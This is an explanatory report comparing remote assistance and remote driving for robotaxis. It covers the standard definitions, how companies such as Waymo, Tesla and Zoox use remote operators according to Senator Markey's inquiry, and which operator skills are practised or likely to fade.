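# Remote assistance and remote driving: which human skills each role keeps and which it lets fade

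## What separates remote assistance from remote driving?

In a driverless vehicle, such as a robotaxi that carries paying passengers around a city, a computer system drives and nobody is at the wheel. The software sometimes meets situations it cannot resolve, so the companies that run these vehicles employ remote operators, who help over a wireless link. In remote assistance, the operator gives the vehicle information or advice, and it goes on driving itself. In remote driving, the operator takes over some or all of the driving in real time. The two jobs use different skills, and people tend to lose skills they don't use, so it matters which job an operator has been doing when something unusual happens on the road.

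Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a double-parked van and can pass it only by crossing the double yellow line into the oncoming lane. It stops and signals a person in the fleet's operations centre. That person can watch the vehicle's camera feed and steer past the van with a joystick linked wirelessly to the steering and brakes, or can send instructions and let the vehicle make the pass by itself. The passenger might not notice which method was used. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the industry's standard vocabulary, used a similar case in an interview with SAE International, the engineering association that publishes the standard.

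The robotaxi's automated driving system (ADS) drove the car until it stopped. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines an ADS as the hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The term covers Levels 3 to 5 on a scale that starts at 0. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system can bring itself to a safe stop without help but works only under certain conditions. A Level 5 system has no such restriction. One of the standard's examples of Level 4 is a driverless ride-hailing car confined to a mapped area.

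The driving task here is the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres such as the pass around the van, and making the vehicle noticeable with its lights and horn. It does not include choosing the destination or the time of the trip. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which the designers meant the ADS to work, which can include places, hours, weather and types of road. The robotaxi's designers make an important choice when they decide whether its domain includes driving on the wrong side of a double yellow line.

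If the trip cannot continue, the ADS must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. The vehicle may pull onto the hard shoulder or just stop in its lane, which holds up the traffic behind.

### The standard definitions

J3016 defines remote assistance as a person at a distance supplying "information or advice" when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS performs the complete dynamic driving task even while it is getting help. SAE International gives two examples. In one, a vehicle reports that it cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and the remote assistant gives it a new path around them. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to carry on.

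Remote driving is "real-time performance of part or all" of the dynamic driving task, or of the fallback, which is the response to a failure or to the vehicle leaving its design domain. A remote driver steers, watches for hazards and has the authority to overrule the automated driving system (ADS). The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, draws the same boundary, defining remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle" (AVSC, 2023).

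Wendling also concluded from her double-parked van that a vehicle is Level 3 if the person uses the joystick and Level 4 if the person sends instructions. J3016 is less strict. In one of its examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle has a failure on a closed campus and parks itself at the roadside, and a remote driver then drives it home. The example makes sense if the level depends on whether the vehicle needs a human to reach safety. Wendling's joystick vehicle had also stopped safely by itself, so on that reading it could be Level 4 too. A robotaxi's level is therefore a poor guide to what its remote operators do.

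The April 2021 edition of J3016 is now more than five years old, and no newer edition appears to have replaced it. ISO publishes the same technical content under the number 22736, and in July 2026 it still listed ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) as a published first edition. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the German standards institute's project entry, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. A separate ISO project, to classify the ways in which humans support automated vehicles remotely, began only in January 2026, according to DIN's *Intelligent transport systems*. The drafters of United Nations vehicle rules have also had difficulty with the vocabulary. A proposed revision of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace a passage on the lack of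 consensus about "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" with an explanation that the two terms mean the same thing.

### Where the vehicle uses the input

The SAE definitions leave some cases hard to classify, such as when the operator sits at a steering wheel but turning it does not turn the vehicle. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), from German research institutes, universities and companies, propose a test in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road*, a conceptual paper with no experiment. They argue that the role depends on the stage of the vehicle's own processing at which the operator's input arrives, not on the operator's equipment or actions.

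They divide that processing into three stages:

- **Sense.** The vehicle works out where it is, identifies the objects around it, and predicts where they will go.
- **Plan.** It picks a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, then a path free of collisions, then a speed for each part of the path.
- **Act.** A controller turns the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

A person is assisting if the vehicle processes their input only at the sense or plan stage, and driving if the input goes to the act stage, straight to the controllers or actuators.

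A yes-or-no answer such as "Yes, it is only a bag" changes the vehicle's picture of the scene, which belongs to the sense stage, and the software still chooses the path and speed. A waypoint is a point or path that the assistant proposes, like the route around the roadworks. (J3016 uses the word differently, for a choice made in planning a trip.) It enters at the plan stage, where the vehicle can check, replan or override it before following it. Releasing a manoeuvre also belongs to the plan stage. The vehicle proposes to pass the van on the left, the person approves, and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre. German law has provided for this arrangement since 2021. A "technical supervisor" may release a manoeuvre or suggest another, but the vehicle must verify it and refuse if it might endanger someone. Shi and colleagues therefore class the technical supervisor as a remote assistant.

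Suppose a vehicle stops at a dark patch on the road because it cannot tell whether the patch is a shadow or an obstacle. The operator, at a desk with a wheel and pedals, drives through the patch on screen. The software treats this as confirmation that the patch is safe to cross and discards the steering angles. By the Shi test this is assistance, even though an onlooker in the control room would be sure the operator was driving.

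This is a clear way to decide who is performing the dynamic driving task. It is a rougher guide to human skill, because it sorts the roles by what the vehicle does with the input, while skill depends on what the person does and sees. The operator who steers through the shadow moves a wheel but never sees the vehicle respond and never has to correct it, so the practice is worth little. Remote drivers may also get little practice at some skills. Shi and colleagues note that adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping aids may stay on while a person drives remotely, and that the vehicle may draw a suggested path on the camera picture for the driver to follow. A person using all of these aids might do little steering or planning and would still be a remote driver.

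### The British line

Britain's national standards body, BSI, draws the line differently. Under its vocabulary (BSI, 2023), a person is driving remotely if he or she does any one of several things from beyond line of sight. These include steering, braking, removing a brake, accelerating and "monitoring the driving environment with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". BSI adapted the wording from advice that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gave to the government in 2023. The previous edition of the vocabulary, from March 2022, had followed SAE. BSI's definition of remote assistance correspondingly excludes immediate safety-critical interventions.

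Under the BSI definition, an operator who watches one robotaxi's cameras so that she can press a stop button is a remote driver, even if she has no means of steering the vehicle. She becomes one as soon as she starts watching for that purpose, whether or not she ever presses the button. Shi and colleagues do not treat monitoring as a separate role, and they count it as assistance when a person notices a vehicle defect and deactivates the system. By their test, her stop command would be driving only if it went directly to the brakes.

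The contrast with SAE is less sharp than it looks. J3016 gives the example of a car that parks itself while its owner stands outside, holding down a button on the key fob and watching the car's path. If a dog runs in front, the owner releases the button and the car stops. The owner is a remote driver, because watching for the dog is part of the driving task and the parking feature does not do it fully. But that feature is only Level 2 and relies on the owner to watch. A Level 4 robotaxi is supposed to monitor the road itself, and J3016 is rather unclear about whether a person who also watches the road remotely is performing "part" of the task.

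The British wording makes a large difference to which skills a remote driver practises. A remote driver with a joystick must hold a lane and judge speed from a video picture. The woman at the stop button must keep her attention on a scene where nothing happens for long stretches, recognise danger early, and decide quickly. After a year she would have practised no steering, yet she would have the same job title as someone who had steered every day. Any claim that remote drivers keep their control skills therefore needs to specify which remote drivers. The confusion continues, since FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an EU-funded glossary, keeps the SAE wording.

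### When advice takes the vehicle out of its depth

Shi and colleagues argue that the ADS can be relied on to avoid a collision after a remote assistant's mistake only inside the operational design domain. There, an assistant may release a manoeuvre and look away. Outside it, an assistant can tell the vehicle that an area is drivable when the vehicle would have stayed out based on its own processing. The vehicle may then ignore an object it had already detected. Because its collision avoidance is no longer reliable, they hold that the person must monitor the vehicle continuously.

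The argument is based on how the system works rather than on crash data, but it is hard to fault. A remote assistant says "it is only a bag" to make the vehicle discount something it has detected. If the bag turns out to have a brick in it, the software has already accepted the wrong answer.

In the double-parked van example, the robotaxi might not be designed to use the oncoming lane. If the assistant sends it a path around the van, this is still assistance under the Shi test, because the path enters at the plan stage. But the assistant now has to watch the whole pass, which is of little use without some way to stop the vehicle. That comes very close to the British description of a remote driver. Under the BSI wording, an operator could begin a request as an assistant and finish it as a driver without touching a steering control, and perhaps without noticing the change. This is an inference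 from comparing the two definitions, and no source puts it quite this way. If it is right, a job that looks like pure advice can suddenly require a driver's alertness.

### The skills at stake

Shi and colleagues explicitly leave open which skills each role requires and how much the roles differ. Addressing these questions requires a few terms from the study of people at work.

Motor skill is the ability to control something continuously by hand and eye. The person who steers around the van moves the joystick, sees the effect on a screen, and corrects. The effect appears late because both the command and the video take time to arrive. This delay, called latency, makes remote steering a different skill from ordinary driving. Someone who has driven ordinary cars for twenty years has never had to allow for it, or to steer without the feel of the car.

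Situation awareness is knowing what is going on well enough to act on it. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels. The operator must perceive what is there, such as a van with its hazard lights on, a cyclist or an approaching car. She must understand what it means, for instance that the van is parked and not waiting in a queue. She must also project what will happen next, such as whether the approaching car will reach the gap before the robotaxi has cleared it. An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next, for example by seeing every object but misjudging the gap.

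Diagnostic skill is working out why the vehicle is stuck or mistaken, including finding faults that it has not reported. It depends more on understanding the machine than the street. For example, when the robotaxi reports a lane blocked by a van, it may have stopped because dirt on a camera made the free lane look blocked as well. Without that fault, it could have passed the van without help. An operator who just approves the pass gets the vehicle around the van but misses the dirty camera. German law requires this kind of inquiry after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The technical supervisor must investigate what triggered the manoeuvre before the vehicle leaves the minimal risk state.

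The definitions alone imply that a remote driver who steers uses motor skill, that a remote assistant does not, and that both need situation awareness. Either might also need to diagnose a fault. This kind of task analysis identifies what the work demands, but it cannot show how well people do the work or how long they stay good at it.

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use, and the retention interval is the time since the person last practised it. Other failures are easily mistaken for decay. Suppose three operators each clip the kerb while remotely steering a stranded vehicle out of a junction. Anna was good at remote steering in a previous job but has not done it for two years. Ben has only ever worked as an assistant. Carla steers remotely every day, but a colleague spoke to her at the wrong moment. Only Anna's error could be due to decay. Ben never had the skill, and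 Carla had a lapse, which is a momentary failure by someone whose skill is intact.

The incident report might be the same for all three, but the remedies differ. Anna needs practice, Ben needs to learn the skill from the beginning or have a job that never requires it, and Carla needs a quieter room. In August, AVSC (2026) published industry guidance on training remote assistants that provides for both recurrent and remedial training, so AVSC at least expects that initial training will not always be enough.

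To show that a skill has decayed, a researcher has to measure it while it is fresh and again after a known interval without practice. No long-term study appears to have done this with robotaxi operators, so claims about which skills they lose have to rely on task analysis, experiments with other people and skills, experience in aviation and medicine, and a few incidents on the road.

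## What do remote operators of robotaxis actually do?

Most remote operators of American robotaxis are remote assistants, who mainly answer queries that the vehicles send. Tesla's operators can also drive a stranded car at low speed.

Much of the public information about this work comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. His office published their replies in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from the driverless-truck company Aurora. The companies were describing themselves to a critic, and apart from one outside audit of Waymo, we have no independent evidence for most of what they said.

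### One request at Waymo

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. Its blog post about its remote assistants, *Fleet response* (2024), gives an example involving roadworks. A vehicle approaches traffic cones in an odd pattern, and its software cannot determine which lane they are meant to close. The vehicle sends a question to the operations centre, and Waymo's system routes it to an available agent who has passed a certification test for that type of request.

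While the ADS waits for an agent's reply, it keeps trying to resolve the situation. Often the scene changes or becomes clearer, and the vehicle no longer needs help. In its letter to Markey, Waymo claims that the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent replies. The ADS also sends some requests when it could confidently proceed without an answer.

The agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software detects around the vehicle. The agent can also rewind the video, for example to see whether a worker has just moved a cone. Comparing the two views can help the agent notice software errors, such as a cone that might appear in the video but be missing from the 3D picture.

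The agent then replies, and for the cones it may be enough to indicate which lane is closed. Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026) reports that a Waymo spokesperson told the news site Decrypt that agents mostly answer multiple-choice questions from the vehicle. In harder cases the agent can request a particular lane, and in the most complex ones propose a waypoint.

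The ADS checks the advice against what it perceives and can follow it, wait, or reject it. Waymo's letter cites a video in which the vehicle does not take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road clears, the vehicle backs up to make room, the agent suggests rejoining the road, and the vehicle does so.

On average, a few seconds pass between a request and the reply, including the time the agent spends looking and thinking. The agent then returns to a general pool, and the next request may come from a different vehicle. Waymo stresses that its agents do not continuously watch a vehicle or group of vehicles for signs of trouble. An agent therefore starts each request without having seen what led up to it, and may move on before the outcome is clear.

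Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the car is occupied or clean. If remote help can't get a stuck vehicle moving, Waymo can send roadside staff to drive it away.

In 2025, TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, spent several days auditing one of Waymo's remote assistance sites. According to Waymo, the auditors checked whether the agents' work was remote assistance and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice. The audit is good evidence about the type of work agents do, but it doesn't show how much of each task they do.

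### Seventy agents for three thousand vehicles

As of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They supported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent on duty and, averaged over the week, roughly 340 miles and 34 rides for each hour an agent worked.

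These numbers don't show how busy the agents were. They are consistent with each agent handling a request every two minutes, or nearly one per ride, and with each handling one every ten minutes, or about one for every six rides. An agent would get far more practice at the first rate.

The February figures are also dated. Waymo served six US cities then and 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Waymo does not appear to have published newer figures for staffing or latency. It says software improvements have cut the number of requests per mile, so the number of agents may not have grown in proportion to the fleet.

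Half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. The median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for the Philippine ones. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters to an agent who spends several seconds on a question about traffic cones, but it would matter a great deal to a remote driver. A car at 30 mph travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds.

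Waymo's most senior assistants form a separate Event Response Team, which works only in the United States and handles the most complex cases. They respond to collisions, talk to riders and the police, collect data for reports to regulators and arrange towing. Much of this work is coordination, which is quite different from advising a vehicle about a lane.

A nighttime incident in Austin, Texas, suggests some limits of remote help. A Waymo attempting a U-turn near a mass shooting stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance, which found another route. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's specialists, climbed in, disengaged the automated system while in contact with them, and drove the car into a parking garage. The remote staff helped him but did not move the car themselves.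 Waymo says the episode took less than three minutes.

### When remote staff can move the vehicle

One Waymo tool comes close to remote driving. If a vehicle has stopped on a high-speed road, in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team could prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo told Senator Markey that, as of 17 February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

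Waymo does not say whether the prompt goes to the vehicle's planning software or straight to the controllers, so we can't tell from the Shi test whether this is remote driving. The answer matters less for the agent's skills, because the speed and steering angles are fixed. The hard part is deciding whether the way to the shoulder is clear and when to start or stop.

Tesla goes further and lets remote operators take direct control of a robotaxi after every other intervention has failed, according to its letter to Markey of 26 March 2026. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere in the letter Tesla says the car must be stationary. The system then limits them to 10 mph. This is meant to move a car out of an awkward place without waiting for a first responder or Tesla employee to arrive.

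Before that point, a Tesla operator can give advice, change the car's path or destination, reboot a system, or "nudge" the car a short distance forwards or backwards. Operators watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them. On this account, Tesla operators usually assist and rarely drive, though Tesla does not disclose how often they drive.

The speed limit makes remote driving easier because the car travels less far before the driver's correction takes effect. With a total delay of 300 milliseconds, it would travel about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and less than 30 centimetres at 2 mph. But an operator who slowly drives a car out of a car park twice a year still has to steer using delayed video, with little recent practice. Tesla describes behind-the-wheel training and simulated cases before operators start work, and coaching when an audit finds a gap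 in their knowledge. It mentions no regular remote driving practice after they start.

Two crashes confirm that Tesla's remote operators have driven cars on public roads. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one in July 2025, when a remote operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence, and another in January 2026, when an operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers. Walford (2026), writing in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* in July, reported a new batch of Tesla filings that included a collision involving a remote operator.

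### The other companies

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, calls its remote assistants tacticians. They can assess a scene or suggest a path, but they cannot drive the vehicle, and the ADS determines whether and how to follow their suggestions. Their screens show what the vehicle's sensors pick up, including sound, and the ADS's planned next move. Seeing the plan should help with diagnosis, because a tactician may be able to spot a bad one before the vehicle carries it out.

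Zoox is less clear than Waymo about whether its remote staff watch the cars as they drive. It told Markey that its remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but also that tacticians are not in the loop until the ADS sends a request. This could mean that staff monitor the status of the whole fleet but nobody watches the road ahead of any one car. The difference would matter under the British definition of remote driving, which can include watching the road in order to intervene.

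At Motional, another robotaxi company, the vehicle stops and sends a proposed plan with its request. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents also suggest or approve choices when the vehicle would have to go beyond its pre-approved behaviour. An agent who mostly approves plans needs to recognise a bad one, which takes less work than making a plan from scratch but may be easier to do carelessly.

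The table combines what the companies wrote in their letters with figures that some of them gave Markey's office afterwards.

| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle directly? | One-way latency | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Only the 2 mph shoulder tool | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad), medians | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given | Austin, Palo Alto |
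| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | United States |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Las Vegas |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Ann Arbor |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | United States |
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Not given | Pittsburgh; Coppell, Texas |

Chinese practice is harder to establish. Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on automated driving, says in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (2026) that Baidu's Apollo Go and its competitor WeRide use remote operators who can drive the vehicles. Waymo also contrasts itself with Chinese companies that use remote driving, but it has an interest in the comparison. Neither account gives a speed limit, a staffing figure or the frequency with which Apollo Go's operators take control. These operators may not get regular driving practice, even if they can drive the vehicles.

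Vay, a German company, is a better example of a service built on remote driving, although it does not run robotaxis. In the service it opened in Las Vegas in 2024, a remote driver brings an empty rental car to the customer, who drives it and then leaves it for a remote driver to collect. These remote drivers routinely steer through a video link. Vay was not among the seven companies Markey questioned, so there is no comparable letter about its latency or training.

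### What the companies would not tell Markey

Markey sent his letters on 3 February 2026, each with 14 questions, and his staff followed up with the companies for more detail. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, presents the findings, which are based on the companies' answers. Nothing in it suggests that the staff watched operators at work or inspected the companies' logs.

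All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators step in. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and added that a raw count of requests would be a poor measure of its software, because its automated driving system resolves most of them without help. May Mobility argued that companies count interventions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies hide the numbers because they would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are" (quoted from *Wired* in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*).

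Waymo's objection to the raw count is reasonable. But Markey also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan, and Waymo withheld that figure too. It would have excluded requests that disappear from the agent's screen because the ADS resolved them itself. Its absence is the more serious gap for anyone studying skill, because agents get practice only from the judgements they make.

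Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 the share was about 6%, because the vehicles had become better at changing lanes and going around things. The company gave no total, so we can't tell how many such cases an agent still sees, but the mix of work can clearly change greatly in a few years. An agent who became good at finding ways around obstacles in 2022 may now spend the day on other problems.

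Senator Markey's office found that Waymo was the only company with a substantial share of operators who lacked a US driving licence. Waymo's agents in the Philippines must hold a local licence, and the company says it trains them in the road rules of the places they support. Motional made an exception for a few staff who could not get a licence because of a disability. Markey's office treats a US licence as a basic safety requirement. That seems reasonable as a check on knowledge of the rules, but a licence is weak evidence of skill at this job. The driving test does not measure how well someone understands a street through a vehicle's cameras, and a person can hold a licence for years without driving.

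The latency figures varied widely, as the table shows. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard sets a comparable limit for remote assistance. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose operators are known to drive on public roads, gave no latency figure.

Senator Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also announced a bill that would set standards for operators' location, latency and qualifications and require companies to report more. In Washington, DC, a revised bill would let officials limit remote operators' hours and set the number of operators per vehicle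 (Rogers, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, 2026). Without such reporting rules, outsiders will probably still know what operators are allowed to do but not how often they do it.

### Is assistance a safety function?

Most of the companies told Markey that remote assistance keeps trips moving and that their vehicles are safe without it. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox wrote that its tacticians don't need to respond in real time to avoid a collision, and that a robotaxi would not follow advice that was based on outdated information and conflicted with actual conditions. Motional described assistance as support, not as a substitute for autonomy or a failsafe. If the companies are right, a slow answer delays the passenger and annoys the drivers behind.

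Miller argues that remote assistance is ordinary, since taxi drivers also radio their dispatcher when something confuses them, and nobody concludes that they can't drive. He thinks the alternatives are worse, because a vehicle without remote help must either stop or proceed on a guess when it meets a situation it can't handle.

This argument is convincing for imminent collisions. A person who takes several seconds to reply cannot stop a car from hitting a child who has run into the road, and the companies don't rely on such a person to. Markey's office rather overlooks this when it warns that every millisecond counts for a vehicle that needs guidance in a dangerous situation.

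The office's concern about bad advice is better supported. It cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies say the ADS will reject dangerous suggestions, but it requests help because it is uncertain about something. If it is uncertain whether the vehicle is allowed to go, checking that the path is clear won't reveal a wrong answer.

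Stopping can also cause harm. Waymo built its shoulder tool as an extra safeguard for vehicles that have stopped beside fast traffic, and its car in Austin was stationary when it blocked the ambulance. The companies' descriptions of how remote staff affect safety are not entirely consistent. Waymo calls asking for extra context a "helpful safety redundancy", and Tesla wrote that its remote roles play "a critical part in supporting vehicle safety". People on the road can get hurt if a remote assistant misreads the scene, even though the assistant is not there to prevent an imminent crash.

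## Which skills does each role use, and how often?

How much practice an operator gets depends on which steps of a case she handles herself and how many cases of each kind she receives. No robotaxi company publishes the number of cases.

### One case at the roadworks

Suppose roadworks have closed one lane of a street, and a worker is waving traffic through the other. A robotaxi stops at the cones and sends a request. The remote operator who takes it may have to go through seven steps.

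The operator starts by working out what is happening at the scene, because a moment ago she was dealing with another vehicle, possibly in another city. She did not see the queue form or the worker stop the cars in front, which a driver coming down the street would have seen.

The remote operator then interprets the worker's hand signals. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, use hand signals at a construction site as an example of something a person reads easily and an automated vehicle probably can't. The signals are harder to read on a screen. The worker may be waving at the robotaxi or at the lorry facing it, and he may have changed his mind by the time she answers.

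The third step is to find out why the ADS is stuck. It may not recognize the wave. It may have registered a cone in the wrong lane, so that it treats the whole street as closed, or it may predict that the worker will step out in front of it. These are different faults, although "Yes, proceed" might get the vehicle moving in all of these cases.

Next the operator chooses an action, such as waiting or taking the open lane, and tells the vehicle. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on what happens after driverless vehicles stop, argues that guidance must take a form the vehicle can interpret safely and without ambiguity. A human driver would understand "go when he waves, and keep well clear of the digger", but the operator may have only a yes button, or a map on which to place points.

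She checks whether the vehicle does what she meant and whether the worker is still waving it on. Throughout the pass, someone or something also has to steer, hold a speed and brake.

The table shows what she has to do to use each of three tools in this case. It is a task analysis based on how the tools work, not on observations of operators.

| Step | Yes/no prompt | Waypoint | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
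| Build a picture from a cold start | Yes | Yes, including the space along the path | Yes, and she must keep it current |
| Interpret the signals | Yes | Yes | Yes, including any change on the way |
| Find out why the ADS is stuck | Optional | Optional, but it helps her propose a path the ADS will accept | Optional |
| Choose an action | Accepts or refuses one | Chooses a path | Chooses path and speed, and revises both |
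| Express it | One click | Places points | Uses the steering and speed controls |
| Check the result | Brief, if at all | Brief, if at all | Continuous |
| Control the motion | No | No | Yes |

Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, divide the work in much the same way and assign tactical decisions, such as which manoeuvre to use, to both roles. The entries for checking the result assume that the vehicle stays inside its operational design domain. If the waypoint takes it outside, the assistant has to keep watching as well.

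None of the tools requires the operator to diagnose why the vehicle stopped. An assistant can click "yes" because the lane is plainly open, and a remote driver can steer past the cones without learning what caused the stop. Remote driving may make diagnosis easier to skip, because the driver does not need the ADS to accept her plan. Whether operators practise diagnosis therefore depends much more on what their employer or the law requires after the vehicle is moving again than on which role they have.

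The yes/no prompt also requires little planning. An assistant who spends her shifts approving manoeuvres practises recognising an acceptable plan but may rarely have to devise one. Waymo's agents use both kinds of tool, so two people with the same job title could practise quite different skills, depending on which requests the system sends them.

### Why remote driving is a skill of its own

When a remote driver turns the wheel, she sees no change for a fraction of a second, whereas a driver in the car sees and feels it respond immediately. The natural reaction to the delay is to turn the wheel further. By the time the video shows the turn, the car has turned too far, and she may then overcorrect the other way. To avoid weaving, she has to make a small correction, wait for its effect, and steer for where the car will be when the command arrives.

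People can learn to allow for a delay if it stays the same. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), a study of wireless networks for remote driving, cites earlier work indicating that remote operation tolerates small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. If the delay keeps changing, the driver often misjudges how far ahead to steer.

A remote driver also has more trouble judging speed and distance. Ordinary video is flat, so she loses some depth cues, and the image may be distorted at the edges. She also feels no motion. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, point out that a driver in the car can feel the slope and the car's speed. They recommend that tests of remote drivers ask specifically about slope and speed, since a remote driver could easily miss them.

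*Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) gives some idea of what a beginner has to get used to. In its field test, 18 people, mostly students, remotely drove a real car-sized vehicle around an obstacle course in a car park that included a parking space, a tight turn, an obstacle and a stop line. All but one had a driving licence, but 13 had little or no experience of remote operation. Participants practised without a time limit until they felt comfortable, before starting the measured laps.

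Each participant drove the course with three displays: camera video, a view from above built from lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and a combination of the two. Participants finished faster with the combined display, although the difference was only just statistically significant, and they found it less demanding. The display evidently affects how well the same person drives with the same controls. Some of a remote driver's skill is probably specific to her display, and she might have to relearn that part when the company changes her screens.

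The test shows much less about delay, because the operators sat beside the course, the video link added at most 25 milliseconds, and the researchers did not measure the total delay. A driver working over a mobile network from another city would have a harder task. Kuczma and colleagues also tested everyone in a single session of about 45 minutes, so they could not measure how well the skill lasts.

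Suppose a remote assistant drives home from work every evening. She practises reading junctions, predicting what cyclists will do and applying the rules of the road, which should all help her at the roadworks. She also practises steering, but with an immediate response, a full view and the feel of the car, so she doesn't learn to wait for a delayed picture. Her habit of turning the wheel until the car responds is the wrong one for remote driving.

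Driving home doesn't exercise all the judgement a remote assistant uses at work. She never joins her own journey partway through without knowing what has just happened, or has to work out what an automated driving system (ADS) has misunderstood. Waymo tests its agents' spatial recognition and colour vision, which is a reasonable way to select them but can't keep the more specialised skills in practice.

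### What people take in from a video

Mutzenich and colleagues wanted to know what people notice in a remote scene when nobody tells them what to look for. Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation and asking set questions. A participant may have noticed the rain, but the researchers won't find out unless they ask about the weather. The team instead showed ten British drivers eight videos, filmed from a car on motorways, main roads, country lanes and residential streets. After each one, the participants described in their own words what was happening and what they thought would happen next.

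The researchers sorted the answers into six themes for understanding the scene and four for predicting what would happen next. About 30% of the items about the current scene concerned the road, and 21% concerned the driver's own position, speed and decisions. The rest covered other vehicles, manoeuvres, pedestrians and hazards. Participants often mixed understanding with prediction. For example, when one participant was asked what was happening on a bend, she replied that she would be slowing down because she couldn't see round it.

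Endsley's levels of perceiving, understanding and projecting do not seem to be stages that people complete in order. For example, an operator who sees a worker's raised arm at roadworks is probably already guessing what the worker will do next.

A few participants reported things that the video had not shown. One described a second roundabout that did not exist, and another said a car had flashed its lights at her. A third said he had indicated before going round a vehicle, which he could not have known from the footage. The researchers attributed the last error to his expectations of what a driver should do, and they left all three out of their counts. But such errors matter a good deal for remote assistance, because an operator with only a few seconds will fill gaps with what usually happens, and the vehicle may have requested help because something unusual is happening.

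In this small study, ordinary drivers watched recordings of ordinary journeys with the sound removed. A human was driving, and no vehicle was stuck. The themes therefore describe well what people notice on a street, but they don't cover what an ADS perceives or plans, which a remote assistant also needs to know.

### Trying out the assistant's job

Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, came closer to the real job. They built a seven-screen workstation at the German Aerospace Center and analysed results from 34 people whose engineering qualifications matched the German requirements for a technical supervisor. The participants handled three simulated problems:

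- A vehicle had stopped at a puddle that reflected the surrounding buildings, and the participant had to clear it to continue.
- A parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the participant had to set waypoints through the oncoming lane.
- A road was closed, and the participant had to choose one of several new routes.

In some trials they also did a memory task. They heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one before that. This simulated other demands on an operator, such as a request from a second vehicle.

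Without the memory task, participants took six to eight seconds to accept the request, then about 33 seconds to clear the puddle and 51 seconds to set the waypoints. Waymo's average is only a few seconds, but the times aren't directly comparable because the German interface required several clicks and menus.

Participants rated their own situation awareness after each trial, on a scale from −5 to 13. The average fell from about 7.6 with no memory task to 6.0 with the harder version of the task. They also took about seven seconds longer to finish with the harder version than with the easier one. An operator who is handling other demands therefore seems to understand the scene less well, even in a simple case.

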